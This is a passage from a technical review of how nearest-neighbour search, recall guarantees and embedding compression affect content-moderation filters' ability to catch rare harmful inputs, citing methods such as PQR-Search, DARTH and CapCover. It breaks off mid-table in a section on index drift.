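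Most of this damage arose because Loh and Lee had tuned the indexes with stored vectors instead of real queries, as an operator without a query log would have to. When they tuned with 1,000 real queries, the share below 0.99 at $k=100$ fell to 4.5–18.7%, although some indexes could no longer reach the target average at any setting. An operator who tunes an index with entries from the reference set may therefore badly overestimate its recall on live inputs.

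Changes to the stored data also undo the tuning. Loh and Lee built indexes on half of an image collection, then replaced a tenth of the entries five times without retuning. With a partition index, 22.3% of queries then fell short of 0.99 recall, up from 13.5% before the replacements. With HNSW the share grew from 11.1% to 16.7%. It more than doubled, from 7.9% to 17.5%, with Quake, which is designed to hold a recall target as its data changes.

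### A guarantee based on a random rotation

Loh and Lee's own index, PQR-Search, comes with a guarantee for each query $q$:

$$\Pr[\text{Recall}(q)<\tau]\le\delta.$$

Here τ is a target for search recall, not the similarity threshold, and δ is the highest acceptable chance of missing that target. That chance comes from a random rotation that the software draws when it builds the index. It doesn't depend on which queries are common, so the guarantee also covers inputs unlike anything the operator has seen.

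For a filter that uses the basic rule, the natural choice is $k=1$ with a recall target of 1. The search is then guaranteed to find the nearest entry with probability at least $1-\delta$, whether the input has a hundred matches or only one.

#### How the search works

PQR-Search starts out as a partition index. For each entry, it subtracts the centroid of the entry's cluster, rotates the result and keeps only the sign of each coordinate. This gives a code with one bit per coordinate. The index also stores the original embeddings. A search then has four steps:

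1. Compute the exact distance from the input to every entry in the two nearest clusters.
2. Take the $k$-th smallest of these distances as the pruning radius. All true neighbours must lie within it.
3. Use the codes to discard entries in the other clusters that are almost certainly outside the radius.
4. Compute exact distances for the remaining entries and return the $k$ nearest. This last step is called re-ranking.

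The third step relies on the law of cosines. Let $x$ be the distance from an entry to its centroid, $\Phi$ the distance from the input to that centroid, and $\rho$ the cosine of the angle between the two directions as seen from the centroid. The entry lies within radius $r$ of the input exactly when

$$\rho\ge\theta=\frac{x^2+\Phi^2-r^2}{2x\Phi}.$$

The software has $x$, $\Phi$ and $r$, and estimates $\rho$ from the code. It discards the entry only if the estimate plus an allowance for error is below θ.

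The six entries from the previous section show the effect. The input was at (7, 5), and a partition index that searched only cluster 1 missed the match at (10, 5). PQR-Search would also start with a nearby cluster. Suppose it visits only cluster 1, where the nearest entry is 6.4 away, so $r=6.4$. It then tests the entries in cluster 2:

| Entry | True ρ | θ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 5) | 1.00 | 0.43 | Kept |
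| (16, 3) | −0.71 | 0.40 | Discarded |
| (16, 7) | −0.71 | 0.40 | Discarded |

The search computes the exact distance to (10, 5), which is 3, and finds the match.

The search can lose a true neighbour only if the code underestimates ρ by more than the allowance. Because the rotation is random, the software can calculate the chance of such an error without any assumptions about the data. For an embedding of 1,024 numbers, the first test reads 128 bits, and the standard deviation of the error is at most about 0.11. To limit the chance of losing a single nearest neighbour to 1%, split equally between the two tests, the first test needs an allowance of about 0.27.

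A search for all $k$ neighbours has to divide its failure budget among them. If it may miss up to $m$ neighbours, the permitted chance of losing each one is

$$\beta=\frac{\delta(m+1)}{k}.$$

Range search can similarly guarantee that the chance of missing even one entry within a fixed radius is at most δ. The permitted chance of missing each entry is then δ divided by the total number of entries.

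#### How often it failed

In tests with recall targets below 1, PQR-Search missed its target in 45 of 4,176,000 trials. When it had to find every neighbour, its failure rate was at most 16% of the permitted rate on unchanging data and, without retuning, at most 23% on changing data.

The average could still hide a few queries that fail often, so Loh and Lee ran 2,000 queries, each at two values of $k$, through 1,000 rotations. They chose the two collections on which the index had come closest to its limit. No query failed more than five times in 1,000, while the limit allowed an average of ten. In another test, the hardest tenth of queries failed at most 0.088% of the time, compared with a limit of 1%.

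The test most like safety filtering used a benchmark for detecting image copies. Range search missed nothing in 50,000 trials, but only 1,850 of those trials had a copy to find.

#### What it costs

PQR-Search reads a code for every entry that simple geometry can't rule out, so its search time still grows with the reference set. Some growth of this kind seems unavoidable. Loh and Lee prove that, in a simplified model, any search with this kind of guarantee must examine, on average, at least a fraction $1-\delta^{1/(m+1)}$ of the places where neighbours could be hidden. Finding a single nearest neighbour with 99% probability therefore requires examining at least 99% of those places on average. PQR-Search saves time by examining most of them with a fast test.

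Because the codes are much smaller than the embeddings, searching with them was on average 23 times as fast as exact search for single queries. With 100 million entries, the server handled 583 to 1,272 queries per second instead of 8 to 12. The platform with a billion images a day would need 9 to 20 servers at that speed.

HNSW is often faster, depending on how strictly the operator tunes it:

| Tuning target for HNSW | HNSW's speed on single queries, relative to PQR-Search |
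|---|---|
| Average recall of 0.99 | 2.5 times as fast |
| At most 1% of tuning queries below 0.99 | 1.1 times slower |
| The same, on two collections of 100 million | 4.8 times as fast |
| Recall of 0.9, tuned on the test queries themselves | 2.0 times as fast |

In the first row, HNSW still left 3.3–29.2% of test queries below 0.99. In the second row, it could reach the target in only 10 of 18 settings. An operator whose inputs resemble the stored entries may reasonably prefer HNSW at very large scale. On out-of-distribution queries, the fastest competing index that reached the strict target took 2.9 times as long as PQR-Search.

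A stronger guarantee adds surprisingly little search time. Cutting δ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 increased search time by 37% on average, and cutting it to 1 in 100 million slightly more than doubled it. For the range searches on the copy-detection benchmark, even the strictest setting changed the time by at most 6.2%.

#### When the guarantee weakens

All queries share one rotation, so if the filter misses an input once, such as a banned image, it may miss every repost of it until the operator draws a new rotation. The software can draw new rotations on a fixed schedule, but it has to recompute every code each time. The operator must also keep the rotation secret, because an attacker who knows it can make the search fail.

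A filter may also use its own search results to determine what it stores, for example by adding an upload when it finds no matching copy. One missed match can then affect later searches. Suppose $j$ earlier searches have led to such storage decisions since the last change of rotation, and each decision depended only on the distances found by exact-recall searches. The chance of failure is then at most $(1+j)\delta$. Setting $\delta$ to 1 in 10,000 keeps it at or below 1% through 99 decisions.

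### Guarantees averaged over queries

Other methods limit the average error over all queries. They rely on conformal prediction, which measures errors on a calibration sample and uses them to bound the expected error on new inputs from the same distribution. In its basic form the guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]\le\alpha,$$

where the average runs over both the calibration sample and the new query.

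*Graph-Based Nearest-Neighbor Search with Recall Guarantees Using Graph Spanners* (2026) describes one such system, CTR. After an ordinary index search, CTR uses a record of the search to decide whether to accept the result or run a recovery search that takes more computation. According to the paper, the basic conformal guarantee is too weak for a single calibrated system because it also averages over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. CTR adds a statistical correction so that its bound holds with high confidence for the sample actually used. The bound still applies to the query population as a whole, not to each individual query.

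Loh and Lee ran CTR with a limit on the average shortfall in recall. Such a limit allows individual queries to fall below the target recall, and in some settings up to 16.4% of them did.

A guarantee that holds only on average over live traffic gives a safety filter almost no protection. In the running example of 10 million inputs with 100 harmful ones, a 1% failure rate allows 100,000 failed searches, which could include all 100 harmful inputs. Calibrating only on harmful inputs would be much better, but if rare kinds made up 5% of them, a 5% limit would still allow failure on every rare one. The operator would need a separate calibration sample for each kind, and rare kinds have the fewest examples.

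### Learned early stopping

A third approach predicts recall during the search and stops once the prediction reaches a target. *DARTH* (Chatzakis, Papakonstantinou and Palpanas, 2025) does this for HNSW with a trained set of decision trees, using signals such as the number of distances computed so far and the distance to the closest entry found. Easy queries stop sooner than hard ones. On average, searches were 6.8 times as fast as HNSW without early stopping.

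DARTH doesn't guarantee its recall target on any particular query. On a collection of 100 million image embeddings with a target of 0.95, 13% of queries fell short, but every query had a recall above 0.80. With the three competing methods, 21% to 28% fell short, and the worst queries had recalls of 0.46 to 0.55.

Chatzakis and colleagues also added random noise to queries to make them harder. DARTH's average recall stayed near its target up to about 10–12% noise, beyond which HNSW itself could not reach the target. On the worst 1% of the noisy queries, DARTH's errors were 37% to 53% smaller than its competitors'. Adaptive stopping therefore helps with hard queries, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum recall for them.

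A successor, *VADER* (Chatzakis, Lu and colleagues, 2026), handles searches restricted to entries that meet some condition. A safety filter might use such a search to compare an input only with entries for a particular policy. *VADER* trains its recall predictor with a larger penalty for overestimates than for underestimates, because an overestimate stops the search too soon. The penalty reduced overestimates from 40% of predictions to about 33%.

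With VADER on one graph index, 27% of queries on average still missed their recall targets. When the target was 0.9, the lowest recall on any query was 0.76. The main tests used only 100 queries per collection, so the worst 1% of queries in each collection was a single query.

Early stopping saves time, but it can't find an entry that the full search would miss, and it may end the search before reaching a lone match. These tests measured recall over at least ten neighbours, usually 50 or more, so a recall of 0.80 doesn't show whether the search found the nearest one. An operator who wants to use either method in a filter would need to measure how often it finds the nearest neighbour.

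### Rejecting inputs before the search

A filter can safely stop as soon as it finds any entry above the similarity threshold, but this saves little time because most inputs are harmless and have no match. Recognising those inputs without a search would save more. *CapCover Filter* (Biton, Hahiashvili and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact pre-check that does this and never rejects an input that exact search would have matched.

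CapCover summarises the reference set as a small number of caps on the sphere of embeddings. Each cap has a centre $u_i$ and an angle $\theta_i$, and together the caps contain every entry. When an input $q$ arrives, the software widens each cap by $\alpha=\arccos\tau$, the largest angle at which two embeddings still match, where τ is again the similarity threshold. It passes the input on to the search if

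$$\angle(q,u_i)\le\theta_i+\alpha$$

for at least one cap. Otherwise it lets the input through without a search.

The proof takes one line. If $q$ matches an entry $x$ that lies in cap $i$, then

$$\angle(q,u_i)\le\angle(q,x)+\angle(x,u_i)\le\alpha+\theta_i,$$

so the pre-check must pass $q$ on. For example, at τ = 0.9 the matching angle is 26 degrees. If a cap extends 20 degrees from its centre, an input 50 degrees from the centre is at least 30 degrees from every entry in the cap and can't match any of them.

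An isolated entry is no more likely to be missed than any other. If it shares a cap with distant entries, the cap has to be wide, which sends more inputs to the search but causes no misses.

#### False positives in the pre-check

The drawback is false positives, which here are inputs sent to the search although they have no match. They take extra time but don't cause wrongful flags, because the search result determines whether an input is flagged.

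Biton and colleagues tested CapCover on five text collections of 80,000 entries each. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.95, a pre-check using 2% of the memory of the original embeddings avoided between about 20% and nearly all of the searches. Running it before exact search raised the number of queries handled per second by 116% on average, with gains ranging from 5% on news articles to 382% on a collection of paraphrases.

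The false-positive rate depends on how much memory the index uses and how tightly the entries cluster. With 0.5% of the original memory, CapCover sent nearly every unmatched query on to the search in two collections, but only 2.6% in the paraphrase collection. On a collection of Quora questions, the rate was still 6% with 10% of the memory. Queries that narrowly failed to match were the hardest to reject, so harmless look-alikes of stored content would usually still need a search.

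The saving also shrinks as the similarity threshold falls, because every cap gets wider. Biton and colleagues tested thresholds down to 0.80. At 0.66, the value proposed in the codebook study, the software would widen every cap by 49 degrees and would probably reject few prompts, so CapCover seems better suited to matching near-duplicate images than to recognising loosely similar text.

An ordinary approximate index is a poor substitute for this pre-check when memory is tight. On the Quora questions, HNSW using about 5% of the original memory missed 16% of the queries that had a match. A compressed partition index using 0.7% of the original memory missed about half of them.

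The guarantee covers only the pre-check. If an approximate index runs after it, that index can still miss a match that CapCover passed on.

### Inputs that resemble no entry

All these guarantees are about finding entries that are already in the index. They don't help the filter catch an input like the violent group's second poster, whose nearest entry scores below the threshold.

In the second section's invented figures for rare kinds of harmful input, a perfect index without compression raised detection recall only from 23% to 30%. PQR-Search with δ at 1% would reach at least 29.7%, because it also makes its final comparisons with uncompressed embeddings. If CapCover ran before the search, the most unusual harmful inputs would get through the filter fastest, because an input far from every cap never reaches the search.

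## What does compressing embeddings cost rare inputs?

A filter can find an input's only match and still miss the input if the match scores below the threshold τ. PQR-Search makes its final comparisons with the original embeddings, so compression doesn't affect those scores. Many large systems save memory by comparing compressed copies instead, which changes every score slightly. The change matters only for inputs that score close to τ. A new example of a rare kind of harm is more likely to score there than a near-exact copy is, and it may have no second match if compression pushes the first below τ.

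Storing each number with four bits instead of 32 seems to reduce performance on rare inputs only slightly. Dropping most of the dimensions or keeping one bit per number can reduce it much more. The evidence comes from search engines, recommenders, language models and copy detection, and none of the experiments tested compression in a safety filter. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that TikTok uses to compare new videos with known harmful ones. One layer of the filter's encoder sets the size of the embeddings, but the paper reports no tests of different sizes or of any other compression.

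### Four ways to shrink a stored vector

An embedding of 1,024 numbers at 32 bits (four bytes) each takes 4,096 bytes. The table shows typical savings from the four common methods.

| Method | What the filter stores | Bytes per vector | 100 million vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1,024 numbers, 32 bits each | 4,096 | 410 GB |
| Fewer dimensions | 256 numbers, 32 bits each | 1,024 | 102 GB |
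| Fewer bits per number | 1,024 numbers, 4 bits each | 512 | 51 GB |
| One bit per number | 1,024 signs | 128 | 13 GB |
| Product quantization | 128 one-byte codes | 128 | 13 GB |

The simplest way to drop dimensions is to keep the first 256 numbers and delete the rest. This works best if the developers trained the encoder to put the most important information first. Otherwise, the operator can use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most and keeps only those.

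Using fewer bits per number means coarser rounding. With four bits, the software divides the range of each number into 16 levels and stores the nearest one. With one bit, it usually stores only whether the number is positive or negative.

Product quantization rounds several numbers together. The software splits each vector into pieces and learns a list of typical values for each piece, usually with k-means. For each piece, it then stores only the position of the nearest value on the list. *Strategies for Searching Video Content with Text Queries or Video Examples* (2016) describes a system that used pieces of eight numbers, or 32 bytes, and lists of 256 values. One byte can identify any of 256 values, so the vectors shrank to 1/32 of their size, with almost no loss in average search quality. For the embedding in the table, the 128 lists, which all the entries share, would take about 1 MB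 in total.

Quantizing the encoder rounds the weights of the neural network that produces the embeddings, but the embeddings themselves can remain at full precision. An operator might do this to run the encoder on cheaper hardware. It affects every new input, even if the reference set is small enough to store uncompressed.

### What an error does at the threshold

Suppose that compression adds a random error to each similarity, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the true similarity is $s$, the chance that the compressed score reaches the threshold is

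$$P(\text{flag})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The table uses τ = 0.80 and σ = 0.02, for an input with one entry near the threshold.

| True similarity | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|
| 0.76 | 2.3% |
| 0.78 | 16% |
| 0.80 | 50% |
| 0.82 | 84% |
| 0.84 | 97.7% |
| 0.90 | over 99.99% |

The filter misses 16% of the harmful inputs whose true similarity to their match is 0.82, but almost none at 0.90. The same error also causes false positives by lifting 16% of the harmless inputs at 0.78 to the threshold. Harmless inputs far outnumber harmful ones, so an operator may have to raise τ to keep the false positives manageable, which lowers recall further.

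Compression is less likely to cause misses for common kinds of harm, because they have more matching entries and the filter uses the highest score. If an input has five matches at 0.82 and their errors are independent, the chance that all five drop below the 0.80 threshold is about 1 in 10,000. An input with one match is missed whenever that single score drops below the threshold. Using the highest score also makes false positives more likely for harmless inputs near a large group of entries. With ten entries at 0.76, the chance that at least one reaches 0.80 is 21%. Compression would therefore tend to cause misses among rare kinds of harm and false positives near common ones. This difference is smaller if similar entries have similar errors.

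The codebook study gives some idea of how many inputs score close enough to the threshold τ for compression error to matter. On Benchmark 1, about half of the harmful prompts scored between 0.725 and 0.79. If τ were in the middle of that range, an error of 0.02 would push roughly 6% of all harmful prompts below the threshold and a similar number above it. Average recall would hardly change, but the filter would catch a different set of prompts.

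#### How large are real errors?

At four bits, the error should be much smaller than 0.02. In an embedding of length 1 with 1,024 numbers, most numbers lie between about −0.08 and 0.08. Sixteen levels across that range are 0.011 apart, and the rounding errors mostly cancel when the software adds up the products. The error in the resulting similarity has a standard deviation of about 0.003.

*RaanA* (2025) gives an empirical limit for RaBitQ, a method that rotates vectors at random before rounding them. For vectors of length 1 with $d$ numbers and $b$ bits per number, it is

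$$|\text{error}|<\frac{5.75}{2^b\sqrt d}.$$

With 1,024 numbers, the limit is 0.011 at four bits and 0.09 at one bit, so four-bit rounding can lose only matches that score within about 0.01 of τ. With 256 numbers, the four-bit limit doubles to 0.022, which doesn't include the effect of dropping the other 768 numbers.

Even small compression errors can change the result when two distances are close. *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?* (2026) compares six ways of compressing vectors. Distances calculated from four-bit vectors had a correlation of 0.997 with the true distances. Even so, two entries were ranked in the wrong order in 2.1% of all comparisons and in 10.1% of the hardest fifth.

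Compression can also shift all scores in one direction. *TurboQuant* (2025) shows that quantizers designed to reproduce the original vectors as closely as possible give biased estimates of inner products, the sums of products in the cosine formula. With one bit per number after a random rotation, such a quantizer shrinks the average score to 2/π, or about 64%, of its true value. The order of search results stays roughly the same, but a match at 0.90 would score about 0.57, and a filter with τ = 0.80 would miss it. An operator who compresses a reference set must either use an unbiased method or reset τ using compressed scores.

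### Fewer dimensions or fewer bits?

Rounding the numbers in an embedding usually harms retrieval less than dropping some of them, if the compressed embeddings are the same size. In *CoRECT*, Caspari, Dinzinger and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on four text encoders, using 65 questions with ten relevant passages each. They mixed those passages with 10,000 to 100 million others and measured recall@100, the share of a question's relevant passages that appear in the first 100 results.

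With the encoder Snowflake V2, cutting embeddings from 768 numbers to 96 sharply reduced recall even in a collection of 100,000 passages. Rounding all 768 numbers to four bits saves the same space but barely changed recall. The older Snowflake V1 lost a lot of recall under both methods, so operators need to test the encoder they use.

*Beyond the Final Embedding* (2026), which studies a system that retrieves stored memories, also found little loss from four-bit storage. Across two models and eight tasks, it cut storage by 81% to 86%, and average recall@10 rose by 0.33 percentage points. Both studies report averages over all queries, which could hide losses on rare items.

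#### Rare items in recommenders

Chen and Li (2026), in *Preserving rare-item recall under a storage budget*, measured rare items separately. The recommenders they studied give every user and item a vector and recommend the items whose vectors have the highest inner product with the user's. They compressed vectors of 300 32-bit numbers to fit within 168 bytes each, including an eight-byte identifier, which leaves room for 40 numbers at 32 bits or 300 at four bits.

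Chen and Li defined rare items as the 80% with the fewest interactions in the training data. The table shows how much of the original model's recall on these items each version kept, along with the smaller version's overall ranking quality. Most of the figures for embeddings of 40 numbers were calculated from ratios in the paper.

| Data | Rare-item recall, 300 numbers at 4 bits | Rare-item recall, 40 numbers at 32 bits | Overall quality, 40 numbers at 32 bits |
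|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla (places) | 98% | 8% | 69% |
| Goodbooks-10k | 95% | 13% | 64% |
| MovieLens-20M | 103% | 25% | 95% |
| Amazon Video Games | 98% | 35% | 84% |
| Amazon Video Games, graph-based model | 97% | 40% | 85% |
| Steam (games) | 95% | 60% | 93% |
| Last.fm (music) | 98% | 79% | 97% |

The version with 40 numbers had the lowest rare-item recall of all seven compressed models in every test. On MovieLens-20M, its overall quality fell by 5% while its performance on rare films fell by three quarters, which an operator looking only at overall quality would have missed.

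According to Chen and Li, a few directions in the embedding space capture most of what distinguishes popular items, so a method that keeps only the 40 strongest directions discards the weaker ones on which rare items depend. The 40-number version kept 85% to 100% of the original recall for the most popular tenth of items, but for the rarest half it kept at most 27.5% on every dataset except Last.fm.

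The firearms adverts and poster from the first section show how the same thing could happen in a filter. Suppose the reference set holds 50 entries like $r_1=(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$, 50 like $r_2=(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$, and one copy of $r_3=(0,\,0,\,1)$, the violent group's poster. The first two coordinates account for 99% of the set's total squared length. If a compression method keeps only those two coordinates, $r_3$ becomes $(0,\,0)$, and the filter can no longer recognise even an exact copy of the poster. Rounding all three coordinates to four bits would leave $r_3$ almost unchanged.

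The recommender results may not carry over to filters. Recommenders learn their vectors from users' choices, and "rare" there covers most of the catalogue. On the rarest tenth of items, the original models already had a recall of 3% or less, so compression couldn't lower it much. Models that Chen and Li trained with 40 numbers from the start also did better on rare items than the cut-down versions, and on three datasets one of them beat the original. So a small encoder isn't necessarily bad for rare inputs, but removing dimensions from a large one may be. Keeping 300 numbers takes 7.5 times as much arithmetic per comparison as keeping 40.

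### Product quantization and sparse regions

Chen and Li didn't test product quantization. The best evidence on how it treats rare entries comes from *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025). Nearest neighbor language models predict the next token (a word or part of a word) partly by looking up similar passages in a store of earlier text. The store holds one vector for each occurrence of a token, so frequent tokens have many entries and rare ones have few.

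Nishida and colleagues built a store of about 117 million vectors from Wikipedia articles. Each vector had 1,600 numbers, or 6,400 bytes, and product quantization reduced it to a 64-byte code. They then measured the distance between each original vector and its reconstruction from its code. The distance was larger for infrequent tokens.

They suggest this happens because product quantization fits the majority of vectors and may fail on the rest. Suppose one piece of an embedding is close to (0.5, 0.1) in 1,000 firearms adverts and close to (0.1, 0.5) in 1,000 drug adverts, but is (0.4, 0.3) in a single poster. If the list holds only two values, k-means will put one in each large group, because moving either towards the poster would increase the total error. The software then stores the poster's piece as (0.5, 0.1), an error of 0.22, while the adverts have errors close to zero. Real lists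 usually have 256 values, but a large reference set also has many more groups.

Rare tokens also had more scattered vectors, mixed in with those of other tokens. For most tokens with fewer than ten entries, an entry's nearest neighbour belonged to a different token. The word "song" had 67,141 entries, and 98.9% of searches returned at least one of them among the 1,024 neighbours. "FreeBSD", an operating system, had six entries, and 52% of searches returned at least one.

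Compression can't explain all of these search failures. The index searched only 32 of its 4,096 clusters, and even exact search would have had trouble with neighbourhoods full of other tokens. Tokens with larger compression errors did tend to benefit less from being looked up, but the correlation was only −0.20, so compression error explains about 4% of the variation. The compression was also extreme, at 100 to 1. In tests by Caspari and colleagues, product quantization did fairly well at moderate ratios and much worse at 32 to 1.

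An operator could give rare entries more weight when learning the lists, so that k-means is more likely to place values near them. Nishida and colleagues call for compression methods with smaller errors but don't test any.

### When one-bit codes work

With one bit per number, a computer can compare two vectors by counting the bits that agree, which is extremely fast. If the software first applies a random rotation, each bit agrees with probability

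$$1-\frac{\theta}{\pi},$$

where θ is the angle between the original vectors in radians. At a similarity of 0.80, this gives an average of about 814 matching bits out of 1,024. At 0.82, the average is 825, with a standard deviation of about 13. A filter that required 814 matching bits would therefore miss about 19% of matches at 0.82, close to the 16% in the worked example.

In *Coordinate Heterogeneity Governs Binary Quantization*, Xiao (2026) explains why these codes work better on some embeddings than others. They suit encoders trained by contrastive learning, which pulls matching items together and pushes others apart. The numbers in these encoders' embeddings roughly follow bell curves and usually take both signs, so the sign bits separate different items.

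The codes fail on GIST-960, a set of hand-designed image features, because all its numbers have the same sign and every vector therefore gets the same code. A random rotation roughly quadrupled recall by mixing the numbers so that their signs differed. On two sets of contrastive text embeddings, rotation changed recall by half a percentage point or less. Adding a second bit, which records whether a number is large or small, raised recall by 11 to 21 points across six datasets.

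Contrastive training alone doesn't guarantee that embeddings compress well. *OmniRetriever* (2026) reports results for two encoders that handle several media, with their embeddings compressed to 512 bits. The share of queries for which the right item ranked first fell from 34.8% to 9.1% for one encoder and from 33.1% to 23.3% for the other. The compression also dropped most of the dimensions, so one-bit rounding may not account for all of the loss. The paper also reports that audio embeddings crowded into a narrow region got the same few codes, and the resulting chance matches inflated some recall figures. The text embeddings in the codebook study were crowded too, which is a reason to be careful with one-bit codes in prompt filters.

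The loss in recall also depends on the size of the collection. For three of the four encoders that Caspari and colleagues tested, one-bit codes reduced recall by at most 1.4 points among 10,000 passages, if the operator chose the better of two rounding rules. Among 100 million passages, the losses for all four ranged from about 3 to 18 points. In a larger collection, more passages have nearly equal scores, so small errors in the scores let more irrelevant passages into the top 100.

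The evidence most relevant to safety filters comes from copy detection. Kazempourradi and colleagues reduced embeddings from DINOv2-S, a general image encoder, from 12,288 bits to 256. At the same strict false-match rate, the share of altered copies detected fell from 61.2% to 51.9%. The compressed version missed at least 15% of the copies the original had caught. It still did slightly better than PDQ, Meta's fingerprint of the same size, which detected 49.5%. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019) explains that PDQ, which doesn't use a neural network, divides an image into patterns of light and dark, and each bit records whether one pattern is stronger than the median.

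### Compressing the encoder

The studies above compressed the stored vectors. In *Where Post-Training Quantization Breaks Text Embedders*, Han (2026) instead rounded the weights of five text encoders and kept the embeddings at full precision. The table shows how much of their original search quality four of the encoders kept, averaged over three collections. Search quality is measured by NDCG@10, which gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the first ten results.

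| Encoder | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 99.8% | 100.4% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| EmbeddingGemma-300M | 100.0% | 100.1% | 97.2% | 65.9% |
| BGE-M3 | 100.1% | 98.7% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| E5-base-v2 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 97.3% | 44.8% |

At four bits, the scores barely moved, but 13% to 22% of the top ten results changed. Han found that about 98% of the documents that dropped out were irrelevant to the query, which is reassuring for a search engine. Still, about 3% to 6% of the relevant documents in the original top ten dropped out, and on a harder medical collection a larger share of the displaced documents was relevant.

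At two bits, the average error in the weights was almost the same for all the encoders, yet some kept most of their search quality and others kept almost none. So an operator can't predict the loss in search quality from the rounding error alone. BGE-M3, the encoder with the most detailed results in the codebook study, was among those that kept almost none.

#### Why retrieval changes more than classification

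Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, found more harm at four bits. In tests using the same types of network for both tasks, quantization changed the top result for 3% to 6% of inputs in classification and 33% to 46% of queries in retrieval.

The difference depends on the gap between the two highest scores. If quantization changes every score by at most ε, the top score can fall by ε while the second rises by ε. The top result is therefore safe if

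$$s_1-s_2\ge 2\varepsilon.$$

Classifier training compares the correct class with every other class, which widens this gap. Retrieval training compares each match with only a sample of other items, so it doesn't ensure that the best item in a large collection scores far above the next. The gap was wide enough for 85.8% of classification inputs but only 3.5% of retrieval queries. Across 2,118 combinations of model, task and settings, fewer top results tended to change when the typical gap was larger relative to 2ε (rank correlation −0.88).

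When quantization replaced a relevant top result, the new one was irrelevant 66% of the time. For four encoders, 15% to 24% of the queries with a relevant document in the top ten lost at least one such document. These losses are larger than Han's partly because Zhou and colleagues counted affected queries rather than documents. They also used one rounding scale for every 128 weights, which gives larger errors than Han's one for every 16.

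A filter's basic rule is less sensitive to compression than a ranking is, because it depends only on whether any entry's score reaches τ, which stays fixed. If compression changes no score by more than ε, the highest score also changes by at most ε, so the decision stays the same whenever that score is at least ε from τ. An operator can measure the share of inputs inside this margin without labels by running both versions of the encoder on the same traffic. That share could be low overall because most traffic is harmless and may score far below τ, so the operator should measure it separately on known examples of rare harm.

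Quantization may also distort embeddings of rare kinds of input more than others. *Toward Multi-Domain and Long-Tailed Quantization via Feature Alignment and Scaling* (2026) argues that standard methods choose rounding levels from overall statistics, which common classes dominate. Differences within rare classes then fall into a few levels, and accuracy drops more on those classes at four or two bits. That argument is about classification networks, and neither Han nor Zhou and colleagues broke their results down by how rare the queries were.

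For classification, Zhou and colleagues sent the quarter of inputs with the smallest gaps through the full-precision network, which recovered 85% to 93% of the lost accuracy. A filter could do the same for inputs that score near τ. It would need a second copy of the reference set, embedded by the full-precision encoder, because the two encoders produce slightly different embeddings for the same item.

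### Re-ranking with full-precision vectors

If the operator has compressed only the stored vectors, the usual remedy is re-ranking. The filter searches the compressed copies in fast memory to make a shortlist, then fetches the original vectors for those entries from disk. It calculates exact similarities from the originals and applies τ to those. This saves memory but not disk space, since the system still stores all the originals.

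The exact scores remove every false positive that compression caused. They also recover a match whose compressed score was too low, if it made the shortlist. If the first search drops the match, the filter never fetches its original vector.

The number of rare inputs the filter loses therefore depends on how it chooses its shortlist. It can accept every entry whose compressed score is no more than a set margin below the threshold. In the worked example, with an error of 0.02 and a margin of 0.06, the first search would accept scores of 0.74 or more. The chance of losing a match with an uncompressed score of 0.82 would fall from 16% to about 0.003%. *RaBitQ-SSD* (2026) describes how search software can set such a margin from RaBitQ's error bound, much as PQR-Search does with its one-bit codes.

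When embeddings are crowded, a wide margin can force a filter to recheck many harmless prompts. On Benchmark 1 of the codebook study, 28% of the harmless prompts scored at least 0.725. A filter with τ = 0.79 and a margin of 0.065 would have to read the original vectors from disk for all of them. At four bits per number, a margin of about 0.01 would usually be enough, and the filter would recheck far fewer prompts.

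The other option is a shortlist of fixed length, such as the 100 entries with the highest compressed scores. *Block-Sphere Vector Quantization* (2026) measures the share of queries whose true nearest neighbour is among the top $k$ compressed results. That share is the upper limit on how often re-ranking those $k$ results can find the nearest neighbour. According to the paper, compression errors matter most when $k$ is small, because a slight change in a score can then push an entry off the list.

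Caspari and colleagues measured the same thing for relevant passages, using Recall@100. In searches of 100 million passages, shortlists from one-bit codes contained 6% to 36% fewer relevant passages than those from full-precision vectors, depending on the encoder. The losses in a filter could be smaller, since a stored example above τ is often the closest entry, whereas a question's relevant passages may rank much lower.

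*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) shows that editing an image can also make the first search fail, because the edited copy can land in a different cell of a compressed index and the search then returns the wrong neighbour. The paper proposes invisibly changing an image before release to move its embedding closer to the compressed version, which improved recall on edited copies by 40%. A moderator can't do this to a harmful image that someone else has already published.

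Operators could also leave the rare entries uncompressed. If kinds of harm with only a few examples made up 1% of a reference set of 100 million, the original embeddings of those million entries would take about 4.1 GB, and most operators could search them exactly. The filter could use a compressed index for the rest, so neither compression nor approximate search would reduce recall on the rare kinds.

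## What happens as content and reference sets change?

Most of the measurements so far describe a filter or an index at a single moment. Four things change during use, and each damages a different part of the filter.

| Change | What it damages | Do routine metrics show it? |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of harmful content appear | Coverage, because no entry lies within τ | No, because the inputs cause no flags and no appeals |
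| Ordinary traffic shifts | The false-positive rate, and the fit between inputs and index | Extra flags and appeals show, but lost matches don't |
| The operator adds and deletes entries | The index | Only if exact search runs beside it |
| The operator replaces the encoder | Every similarity score, and so τ, the index and any compression | Usually, because the number of flags jumps or collapses |

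New kinds of harm are the hardest to notice, because even search recall can stay at 100%.

### Old clusters and new content

In *DEDRIFT*, Baranchuk, Douze and colleagues (2023) measured how slow change affects a partition index, using 86 million embeddings of video adverts published over two years and 84 million Flickr photographs taken over seven. The photographs changed with the seasons, so a summer picture's nearest neighbours often came from earlier summers.

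The index always held three months of content, and 10,000 items from the following month served as queries. One version of the index computed its centroids from its current content, while the other kept the centroids from the start of the series. The table shows search recall over ten neighbours for the adverts, with 16,384 clusters, in the month with the largest gap.

| Distances computed per query | Current centroids | Old centroids |
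|---|---|---|
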